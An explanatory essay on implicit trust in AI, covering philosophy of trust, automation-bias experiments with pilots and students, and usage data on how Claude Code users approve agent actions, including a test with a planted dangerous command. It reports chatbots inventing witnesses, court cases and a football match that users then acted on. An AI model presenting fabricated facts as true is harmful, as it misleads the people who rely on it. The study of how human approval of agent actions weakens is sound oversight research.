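# Implicit trust in AI systems, and whether adopting AI makes people rely too much on automated trust signals

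## Trust, reliance and the argument about AI adoption

Implicit trust in an AI system means relying on its output without asking, at the time, whether that reliance is warranted. Someone who pastes a chatbot's summary into a report unread, or takes the top answer on a search page as settled, trusts the system implicitly, whatever they say about AI in general. The behaviour predates chatbots, and researchers who study pilots and other operators of automated equipment call one form of it automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information. A newer claim is that the wide adoption of AI leads people across society to judge reliability by trust signals (observable cues such as a badge, a score, a confident tone or a familiar brand) and to stop inspecting the thing itself.

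A recent New Mexico case illustrates this behaviour. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer handling the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He later told the state's Supreme Court that he had presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained invented police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons had the transcript, and searching it for the witnesses' names would probably have exposed the problem.

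This is implicit trust in a pure form, but it is weak evidence for any claim about adoption. Courts see the filings that go wrong, not the ones that lawyers checked or that happened to be right. Aarons also said he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact, and nothing in his account suggests that long use had made him less careful.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

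Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will do what one depends on it to do. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on a system's output whether or not one claims to trust it. Psychologists usually describe a sequence in which a person judges a system trustworthy, comes to trust it, and then acts on that trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Some people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, while others call AI untrustworthy and follow it anyway. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Asking people in a survey whether they trust AI therefore does not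 measure their reliance on it.

Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. In the tradition that Annette Baier began in the 1980s, we can trust only agents, and we merely rely on everything else. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by C. Thi Nguyen, illustrates her distinction with a colleague who walks past your door every day at five to noon. If you used the footsteps as your signal to go and teach, you would be disappointed on a day they did not come. You would be betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and forgot, and Baier treats the possibility of betrayal as the mark of trust.

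Nguyen accepts this mark of trust but denies that it applies only to people. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and survivors of earthquakes write of the ground betraying them. The survivors still rely on the ground as much as before, since there is nowhere else to stand, but they can no longer walk on it while thinking of something else. Nguyen argues that one form of trust therefore consists in not questioning that a thing will do its job, and that we can trust objects as well as people in this way. This trust combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. It can give way, but only to reasons much stronger than those that would ordinarily count against believing that the thing will perform, so one uneven paving stone does not end anyone's trust in pavements.

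On Nguyen's account, people can trust something despite having general doubts about it. Nguyen's example is a memory researcher who lectures on how fallible memory is, including her own, but acts without hesitation on her recollection of when her doctor's appointment is. She trusts her memory because she does not question particular recollections. Similarly, a person can sincerely say that chatbots make things up and then act on the next answer without hesitation.

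Accepting one answer unchecked does not establish that a person has an attitude of trust. They may be in a neutral state between trust and distrust, like a hiker who follows a path without examining it but starts looking as soon as it turns bumpy. Implicit trust, as behaviour, can occur in that state too. The argument about AI adoption is mainly about a more stubborn disposition, in which people keep skipping checks even when there is reason to look.

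### Why some implicit trust is unavoidable

Nguyen's case for the unquestioning attitude starts from the limits of the human mind. People can't constantly reconsider every decision, so they settle some matters and resist reopening them, which frees attention for the rest. They have to treat their own memory this way to follow any reasoning that lasts longer than a single moment of consciousness. They also treat things outside their minds this way. Nguyen and his spouse, for example, keep a shared shopping list in an online document, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added the onions or whether the software has lost a line. The list would lose most of its usefulness if they questioned it.

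A patient who takes a prescription relies on the doctor, who relies on a journal article, which depends on the work of statisticians and of the engineers who built the instruments. No patient could check that whole chain, so refusing all implicit trust would mean refusing the prescription.

AI can enter such a chain without people further along knowing. West Midlands Police, in England, sent a city safety group a report on whether to ban supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. In a letter to MPs quoted in The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the chief constable said he had believed the information came from a Google search and only later learned that it came from Microsoft's Copilot. The report's readers did not know that AI had been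 used, so they could hardly have asked whether it was reliable.

If implicit trust is unavoidable, critics of AI have to show that people trust it implicitly where they shouldn't. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they are too quick to build new technology into their own thinking and acting. He also identifies a danger peculiar to such technology. The basic workings of a search engine, for example, can change without its users noticing, so their original reasons for deciding to stop questioning it may no longer hold.

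Trust is misplaced when it isn't warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust uses "warranted" broadly, to cover trust that is justified, well grounded or simply plausible. A narrower standard, calibrated reliance, is enough for a machine's output. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. People can miss this standard by relying on the system too much or too little.

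### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong, measured by the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting an output when it is right, measured by the share of right outputs that a person rejects. If a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, the user's over-reliance rate is 80% and their under-reliance rate is 5%.

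| | System right | System wrong | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| User rejects | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Error rate | under-reliance: 4 of 80 = 5% | over-reliance: 16 of 20 = 80% | |

The user accepts 92 of every 100 outputs, and 76 of those are right. If each question has one right answer, rejecting a right output means ending up with a wrong one. Even if the user replaces all four of the rejected wrong outputs with correct answers, the final score is 76 plus 4, or 80%, the same as the system would score alone. If some of those replacements are wrong, the user and system together do worse than the system alone.

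The acceptance rate on its own reveals very little of this. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance. Then

acceptance = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

and even someone who knows both the acceptance rate and the system's accuracy has one equation with two unknowns. Three users of the same 80%-accurate system can all accept 92 outputs in 100 and differ a great deal:

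| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 0% | 60% | 88% |
| 76 | 16 | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 72 | 20 | 10% | 100% | 72% |

A rising acceptance rate also doesn't show that people have become more careless. If the system improves from 80% right to 95% and the user in the middle row keeps the same two error rates, acceptance climbs from 92% to about 94%. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so the useful experiments plant errors in advance.

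On the same assumptions, a user with middling judgement can make a good system's results worse by second-guessing it. The user improves on the system only if the wrong outputs they catch outnumber the right outputs they reject, that is, if (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *pu*. At 80% accuracy, wrongly rejecting 5% of the right answers cancels out catching 20% of the wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, a user with the same rates loses nearly five right answers for every error caught, and the final score falls to about 91%.

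But this holds for second-guessing, where the user weighs one opinion against another, and not for looking something up. A lawyer who searches a database to see whether a cited case exists will almost never reject a real one, and the check takes a few minutes. Aarons had this quick kind of check available. Much of the disagreement about over-reliance depends on which kind of checking is available and how much effort it takes.

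### The argument in four steps

The claim that adopting AI makes people rely too much on automated trust signals takes several forms, none of them laid out as a chain of premises. The following is a reconstruction of the argument.

1. As people use a system, they check its outputs less.
2. Once they have stopped checking the outputs, they go by cues: the system's manner, its brand, where it appears, what label it carries.
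3. Wide deployment multiplies both the occasions for use and the cues.
4. The habit extends to systems that have not earned it.

If all four steps hold, a society that adopts AI widely will come to accept more wrong outputs than it should, based on signals that do not indicate whether the outputs are right. The first two steps alone would support only a claim about individual users and the tools they know well.

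*AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Hannah Bailey's 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, comes close to the first three. She argues that readers treat fluency as a sign of truth and more readily believe answers that appear inside tools they already trust, such as search engines and email programs. A page of links used to prompt people to open several sources and compare them, but a single synthesised answer does not. She calls the result a "trust trap", in which people come to rely on quick, authoritative-seeming answers and grow less willing to question them.

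The fourth step is more prominent in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* by Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), an article for IEEE Technology and Society about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They criticise the comparison between these models and pocket calculators. People have good reason to stop checking a calculator, because it gives the same answer every time and works in one narrow domain, whereas a language model's output is probabilistic and can cover any subject. Powers and colleagues argue that anyone who treats the two alike transfers old trust to a new technology and relies on it out of habit to save effort, instead of weighing its risks afresh. They likewise argue that people are transferring their long-standing trust in non-profit gatekeepers of knowledge to the companies that deploy the models.

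Both articles rely on other people's findings and general models of trust, and neither reports an original experiment. Each step of the argument needs its own evidence and could be false.

### What would count against each step

Repeated good experience is an obvious mechanism for the first step. Nguyen describes training novice climbers by having them jump off the wall until falling bores them. By then, their evidence that the rope will hold has become a confidence that takes up no attention. Years of decent answers from a chatbot might have the same effect. *Habit, Artificial Intelligence and the Ontological Performance of Trust* (2023) cites survey work in which people with repeated experience of AI trusted it more, though this could equally be because trusting people use AI more. Experience can also reduce trust. Everett and colleagues note that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm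 when they see it fail, above all on a task they think easy. The first step would be false if experienced users caught as large a share of planted errors as new users did. Even if it were true, it would not support the argument about over-reliance if experienced users checked less only where the system had become more reliable.

Even if people do check less, that doesn't settle whether they rely on AI too much. The user of the 80%-accurate system accepts 16 of the 20 wrong outputs in every 100. If that user switches to a 98%-accurate system and stops checking altogether, over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong outputs accepted, rises from 80% to 100%, but the number of errors accepted falls from 16 to 2. Whether the user now relies too much depends on how serious the errors are, since two mistakes in a shopping list matter far less than one invented witness in a murder appeal.

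Psychological research supports the second step, at least in outline. People judge one another's competence and character from very slight cues, often automatically, and Everett and colleagues report that they judge AI systems in the same way when they treat them as social actors. A cue can also look like a check. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a New York trademark case in which a defence lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. Of the 60 cases cited, 14 did not exist. Passing three reviews sounds like a reason for confidence, but it gave no evidence that the cases were real. The lawyer is not a clear example of misplaced trust, however, because he filed more false citations after the court had challenged the first batch, and the judge found bad faith.

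To test the step properly, an experimenter would hold accuracy fixed and vary the cue. If people accepted the system's answers just as often when the cue changed, they would not be relying on the cue. The step would also be less worrying if the cue were informative. If a system sounded hesitant exactly when it was likely to be wrong, a user who went only by its tone would be relying on it in a calibrated way, without having checked any facts.

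The published versions give reasons both for and against the third step. More deployment means more use, and Bailey's point about familiar places suggests more cues as well. But Powers and colleagues also argue that generative AI destroys the value of certain cues. A careful reference letter used to be good evidence partly because it took effort to write, and once anyone can produce one in 30 seconds it stops being evidence of anything. The argument gets stronger if readers go on believing such letters, but readers who notice the change will discount them. Powers and colleagues mention what they call anecdotal reports of teachers who write off a student's dissertation at the first suspicious word. Those teachers may well be making a mistake, but they are not trusting a cue too much. Evidence that people generally discount signals as fast as AI makes them easy to produce would count heavily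 against the third step.

The claim about society as a whole depends on whether reliance spreads to new systems. Everett and colleagues hold as a principle that trust in AI is specific to the agent, so people don't trust all AI systems in the same way, just as they don't trust all people in the same way. If reliance is equally specific, a person might stop checking a familiar assistant entirely and still be wary of the next one. To test this, researchers could give experienced users of one good assistant a worse one under another name, and count how many of its wrong outputs they accept before they have seen it fail. If they accept no more than people who have hardly used AI, their habit of relying on the first assistant has not carried over to the second.

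## Why people miss faults when an automated aid is watching

By the early 1990s, aircraft computers flew the plane, navigated, planned fuel-efficient routes and detected faults. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for this because human error caused many accidents. Psychologists who studied pilots suspected that the new equipment removed some kinds of error and created others, and during that decade they began to measure the new ones.

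In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for the tendency behind two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, a gauge drifts into the red, no message appears, and the pilot doesn't notice. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice despite available contrary information, as when a pilot shuts down the engine named on the computer screen while the gauges show that the other engine is failing.

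Complacency, a related term from studies of people who supervise automated machines, means monitoring a system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. Someone who checks a very reliable machine as often as they should will still miss an occasional fault, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To show that an aid makes people less watchful, researchers need to compare people with and without it on the same events.

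### The flight-task experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulation on a single screen. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and another whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced each event in a corner of the screen and recommended a response.

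The session contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them and recommended the wrong response on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and had told them that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who doubted the aid could therefore check it by looking at another part of the screen.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
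|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 41% and the 3% are the omission rates, and the 65% is the commission rate. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none. (The NASA report's discussion puts these students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses in six make it 59%. The 65% may be a slip for the commission rate.)

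The unaided students' 3% miss rate looks better than it should because any button press counted as noticing those six events, even if it was the wrong button. On the other 88 events, only the right response counted, and they got 82% right. But both groups were scored the same way, so the lenient scoring can't explain the gap between them.

The students with the aid still did better overall. The abstract of the 1999 paper emphasises that participants without automation outperformed those who had it, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Subtracting the 88 events on which it worked from the totals leaves the 12 failures, on which students with the aid responded correctly 5.64 times on average and the others 11.83 times. Students with the aid therefore made about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. If both groups kept the same rates,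 these differences would cancel out if the aid failed on roughly one event in five, though in practice people would probably watch a less reliable aid more closely. Adding up responses also treats all events as equally important, but in a real aircraft one missed engine fire could matter more than many missed waypoints.

The students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its recommendations were right. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. However, the students answered these questions after the flight, so some of them may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

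### Where the attention goes

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias have a common cause in the way people distribute attention. In their account, someone with several things to do at once has an aid that is usually right. Checking its work rarely turns up a problem, so the person shifts attention to tasks that aren't automated and checks the raw information, such as gauges and sensor readings, less often or less completely. When the aid eventually fails, the person may not look at the display that shows the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. The result is an omission error if the aid was silent and a commission error if it gave wrong advice.

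A rival explanation is that people look at both sources, see that they conflict, and believe the computer. Preventing the errors depends on which explanation is right, because making the gauges more prominent would help only the people who don't look at them.

Skitka tested the rival explanation with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine aircraft. The flight computer indicated a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for each and with an airport near or far away. On a scale from +1 (always following the computer) to −1 (always following the gauges), they averaged 0.01. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also showed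 no general preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to look. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because reading that the gauges are 80% reliable is very different from steering with a joystick. The average also obscures a split in the aircraft scenario, where scores clustered around two points, one on either side of zero, because some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

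Manzey's group measured whether people checked an automated aid's diagnoses before accepting them. Participants ran a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The experimenters could therefore tell whether a participant had looked at all the necessary readings, two to four for most faults, before accepting a diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in one earlier experiment and 75% in another accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and only a minority of the people who had opened all the necessary readings made the error.

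That minority shows that simple inattention isn't the whole explanation. Based on their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues suggest that commission errors can arise because people check incompletely, see the contrary information but discount it, or look at it without registering it. They compare this last case to "looking-but-not-seeing". A simulator study of pilots by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) is consistent with this. The pilots had an aid to help them deal with ice on the aircraft. When its information was wrong, they often followed its recommendation even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion, without having to look for evidence, that the recommendation didn't fit.

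The evidence is mixed on whether people put any attention an aid frees into their other tasks. In the flight task, students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult. In the life-support simulation, however, people with an aid did better on their secondary tasks and reported a lighter workload.

### An aid that falls silent and an aid that is wrong

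An aid can fail by giving no advice or by giving wrong advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two failures in an experiment where participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control task. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, so that people came to depend on it. Then, without warning, one group got no advice and another got wrong advice, while a control group worked without an aid throughout. The group that lost its advice became modestly less accurate and took longer. Accuracy fell much more in the group that got wrong advice.

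The flight task allows a similar comparison. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce and followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. In a second experiment with the same simulation, the rates were about 31% and 54%. This comparison is rougher than that of Wickens and colleagues because the two kinds of error had different scoring rules. The wrong recommendations also generally told people to act, and in the car and nuclear scenarios students had tended to prefer acting to doing nothing, whichever source recommended it. Part of the 65% may therefore be a preference for action.

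One plausible reason wrong advice should do more damage than no advice is that it looks just like right advice and gives the person something to do. A person who is waiting for a diagnosis and doesn't get one knows they have to make it themselves. Silence is more dangerous when the aid is a monitor, as in the flight task, because the person also sees no message when everything is fine.

The evidence is mixed on whether an aid's failures do more harm when it does more of the work. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Sarter and Schroeder's results fit this pattern, since wrong information hurt pilots' performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only described the icing. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 engineering students,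 complacency and automation bias were no stronger with an aid that carried out the whole repair once the operator agreed than with one that only offered a diagnosis. Students who had used the most automated version did have more trouble returning to manual control.

### Crews, training and accountability

Airliners have two pilots, and a second person ought to double the chance of noticing a fault. Skitka tested this with 144 students; 48 flew the simulation alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the screen but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Everyone had the aid, which again failed silently six times and gave six wrong recommendations.

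Pairs made as many errors of each kind as people working alone. The arithmetic may have kept some co-pilots from watching the gauges, though real co-pilots have other work too. In a companion NASA study, two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

The same experiment varied the training. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Separately, half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

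| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 (43%) |

The explanation of the errors produced a statistically reliable reduction, but the instruction to verify and the label did not. Even the students who received the explanation followed more than two wrong recommendations in six. Nothing reduced omission errors, although the explanation had covered them too. This may be because a recommendation gives people an occasion to check, while catching an event the aid has missed requires them to keep watching without a prompt, and a few minutes of training doesn't make that easier.

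Accountability worked better. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made these errors less often. This suggests that people in such experiments can check more than they usually do, which fits an explanation based on attention.

### From cockpit instruments to chatbots

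The finding that applies most directly to AI systems is that a general warning is not enough. The students knew their aid made mistakes and, if anything, overestimated how many. A notice under a chatbot's text box that it can be wrong gives users less information than the experimenters gave these students.

*Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites Skitka's work and predicts that doctors who consult such models will make both omission and commission errors. The prediction is based on older kinds of automation. In one study it cites, clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A clinician can check such a reading against the trace, as a student in the flight task could check the gauges.

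Chatbot users often have nothing like the gauges in the flight task, which were on the same screen, were always right and took a glance to read. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together sees only the answer, and has to find and judge another source to check it against. Acting on a wrong answer is over-reliance, but it is a commission error in the strict sense only if contrary information was available. Aarons, the New Mexico lawyer, had the transcript, so his was a commission error, but the people who read the West Midlands Police report had no such document in front of them.

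This matters for proposals to keep AI safe by having a person approve its actions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's meaningful control over an AI system. The aviation experiments support this warning even when the person has perfect instruments. When the screen shows only the system's own output, greater vigilance won't help much unless the person also checks other sources.

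In other respects, chatbot users are better placed than the students were. Most of them aren't steering anything while they read, and they can spend an hour on a doubtful answer, whereas a gauge in the simulation returned to normal after ten seconds. The error rates from the flight task therefore can't serve as estimates for AI advisers, but experiments with AI advisers have produced their own error rates.

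People make errors similar to omission errors when they use AI to look for problems. A programmer may ask a model to review some code, or a tenant may ask for a list of the unusual clauses in a lease. If the model leaves something out, its answer still looks complete, and the programmer or tenant has to read the original to find what is missing. They may skip that reading even if they haven't used the model for long. The students in the flight task made all their errors within about 67 minutes of flying time.

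## How repeated use reduces checking

The argument that adopting AI leads to over-reliance starts with the claim that people check chatbots and coding assistants less over months of use. Some decline would be reasonable, because checks take time and most checks of a good system find no errors. How much is reasonable depends on how long a check takes and how much trouble it prevents.

### When a check is worth making

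Checking an output pays when

(chance of error) × (loss if the error is missed) > cost of checking

In an invented example, a check takes one minute and always finds any error, while a missed error takes 240 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time overall if more than one output in 240 is wrong, an error rate of about 0.4%.

The user doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from experience. If they start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after checking *n* outputs and finding them all correct, they should expect an error rate of 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 12 after ten correct outputs and 1 in 102 after a hundred. After 238 it reaches 1 in 240, and from then on a check is no longer worth the effort on average, so even a diligent user whose checks catch every error eventually stops.

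The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. A system that gets 1.3% of its outputs wrong would still produce 238 correct ones in a row about one time in 20. This is the usual 95% upper bound, roughly 3/*n* for a clean run of *n*, and here it is three times the rate at which checking starts to pay. By the user's own reckoning, there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above the threshold. If the check takes longer, they stop sooner and know even less:

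| Time per check | Checking pays above | Clean outputs before stopping | 95% upper bound on the error rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 in 240 (0.4%) | 238 | 1.3% |
| 5 minutes | 1 in 48 (2.1%) | 46 | 6.3% |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 12 (8.3%) | 10 | 26% |

Checking also depends on what people believe before they first use the system. If someone already believes, perhaps because of the system's reputation, that fewer than one output in 240 is wrong, they will never check.

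Once users stop checking, they also stop learning about errors, because an unchecked wrong output looks just like a right one. If many people use a system that is wrong 1% of the time, about 9% of them will get correct outputs the first 238 times and stop checking. From then on, they lose an average of 2.4 minutes per output to errors, when checking would have taken one minute, and they have no way of noticing. If they reason correctly, their estimate of the error rate stays at 1 in 240. If they mistakenly count every unchecked output as correct, it falls to 1 in 1,240 after another thousand outputs.

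Users learn of some errors when a program crashes or a customer complains, though they then lose 240 minutes instead of one. Other errors come to light months later, or in front of somebody else, as the invented football match in the West Midlands Police report did.

The stopping rule also makes people stop checking too early, because it counts only the time a check is expected to save on the current output and ignores what the user could learn about later ones. If the 239th check finds an error, the expected error rate doubles, and checking becomes worthwhile again, with a net saving of about a minute per output. For someone with 1,000 more outputs to come and no other way of discovering errors, that possibility adds about four minutes to the value of the 239th check. For such a user, checking is still worthwhile after 400 clean outputs.

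All of this assumes that the error rate stays the same. In practice, companies update their models, and users move on to harder questions. A long run of correct email summaries is poor evidence that a model will answer questions about case law correctly.

### Five correct diagnoses, twenty, and one failure

Manzey and colleagues studied how checking changes with experience in their simulated life-support system, where students could click on hidden readings to verify an automated aid's diagnosis. In the first experiment, the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over three 40-minute blocks and then got one wrong. Students opened fewer of the useful but nonessential readings as the blocks went on, but they continued to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as students learning which readings mattered, which would mean that opening fewer readings did not make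 their checks worse.

The students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work, roughly as the calculation predicts. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system.

Yet when the wrong diagnosis came, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Those who missed it were apparently opening readings without taking much in, which a log of opened readings would not have shown.

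The second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested the effect of experience directly. Half got five correct diagnoses before the aid failed, and the other half got 20. In each half, one group had already seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
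| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing a single early failure cut the students' error rate from about 20% to 5%. How long the system had worked well made no statistically reliable difference, and among students who had never seen a failure, those who saw a longer record of correct diagnoses made fewer errors. This is some evidence against the claim that people check less the longer a system works well, but the test was mild. After twenty correct diagnoses, the system's expected error rate is still 1 in 22, and checking took only a few clicks, so neither group had seen nearly enough correct diagnoses to justify no longer checking. The evidence is also limited because the students made only 11 errors in the whole experiment.

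The students' ratings of their own trust rose while the aid worked and fell sharply when it failed. After an early failure, their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, so the ratings alone would have given the false impression that the lesson was wearing off. These students opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure.

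In the calculation, one caught error also has a lasting effect, moving the stopping point from 238 outputs to 478. But the user has to notice the error. In the simulation, a wrong repair left a warning light on red, so nobody could miss the aid's first failure for long, whereas nothing similar alerts someone who pastes a chatbot's faulty summary into a report.

### What Claude Code users approve

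Usage records cover much longer periods than laboratory sessions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Users can approve each action or let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

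The same users also interrupted the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving each action in advance, but with experience they let the agent work and intervene when they see a reason to.

This may well be right, and if so, the fall in approvals overstates the fall in oversight. But users can only interrupt what they notice, and neither figure measures how many wrong actions went through. The figures also don't track the same people from their first session to their 750th. People who get that far have found the tool worth using, and some of them may have trusted it more from the start.

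Anthropic published further figures in August 2026 to justify replacing permission prompts with an automated check as the default setting, so it had a reason to show that people approve carelessly. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

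The 97% acceptance rate proves little by itself, and Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rejected plans show that users don't click "yes" to everything. It makes sense to read plans more closely than routine commands, because plans are much more likely to need changing and a bad one can waste hours. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

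Anthropic also ran an experiment with a planted error. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so the over-reliance rate, as this report uses the term, was 86%.

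The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing in the usage data to a direct measurement of checking that declines with repetition. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

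Repetition also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit from other software. Others may have seen little reason to check, because they were working in a test environment where a destroyed file wouldn't harm their own projects. By the checking calculation, a careful reading then wasn't worth even a few seconds. A programmer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which makes people more careful in other settings.

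### Losing the ability to check

Users who choose to check less may also become worse at checking. A person who is out of practice takes longer over each check or finds fewer of the errors. If they now find only half of the errors, a one-minute check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1 in 120, and a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it was before.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case that automation erodes the skills operators need to supervise it. Engineers automate a process because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and take control when it fails. But people keep skills by using them, so an operator who only watches a screen gradually loses them. The automation is also most likely to hand over control when something unusual has happened, which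 is when the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge thought the first generation of such systems relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would never have acquired those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the most spending on training.

The students in the life-support simulation showed little of this over a few hours. Users of the most automated aid had some trouble returning to manual control. But checking requires skill at diagnosing faults, and all three groups that had used an aid diagnosed faults faster without it at the end than at the beginning.

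Much of the recent concern about AI rests on a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they inspect the large bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, whether the system was on depended on the date of the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

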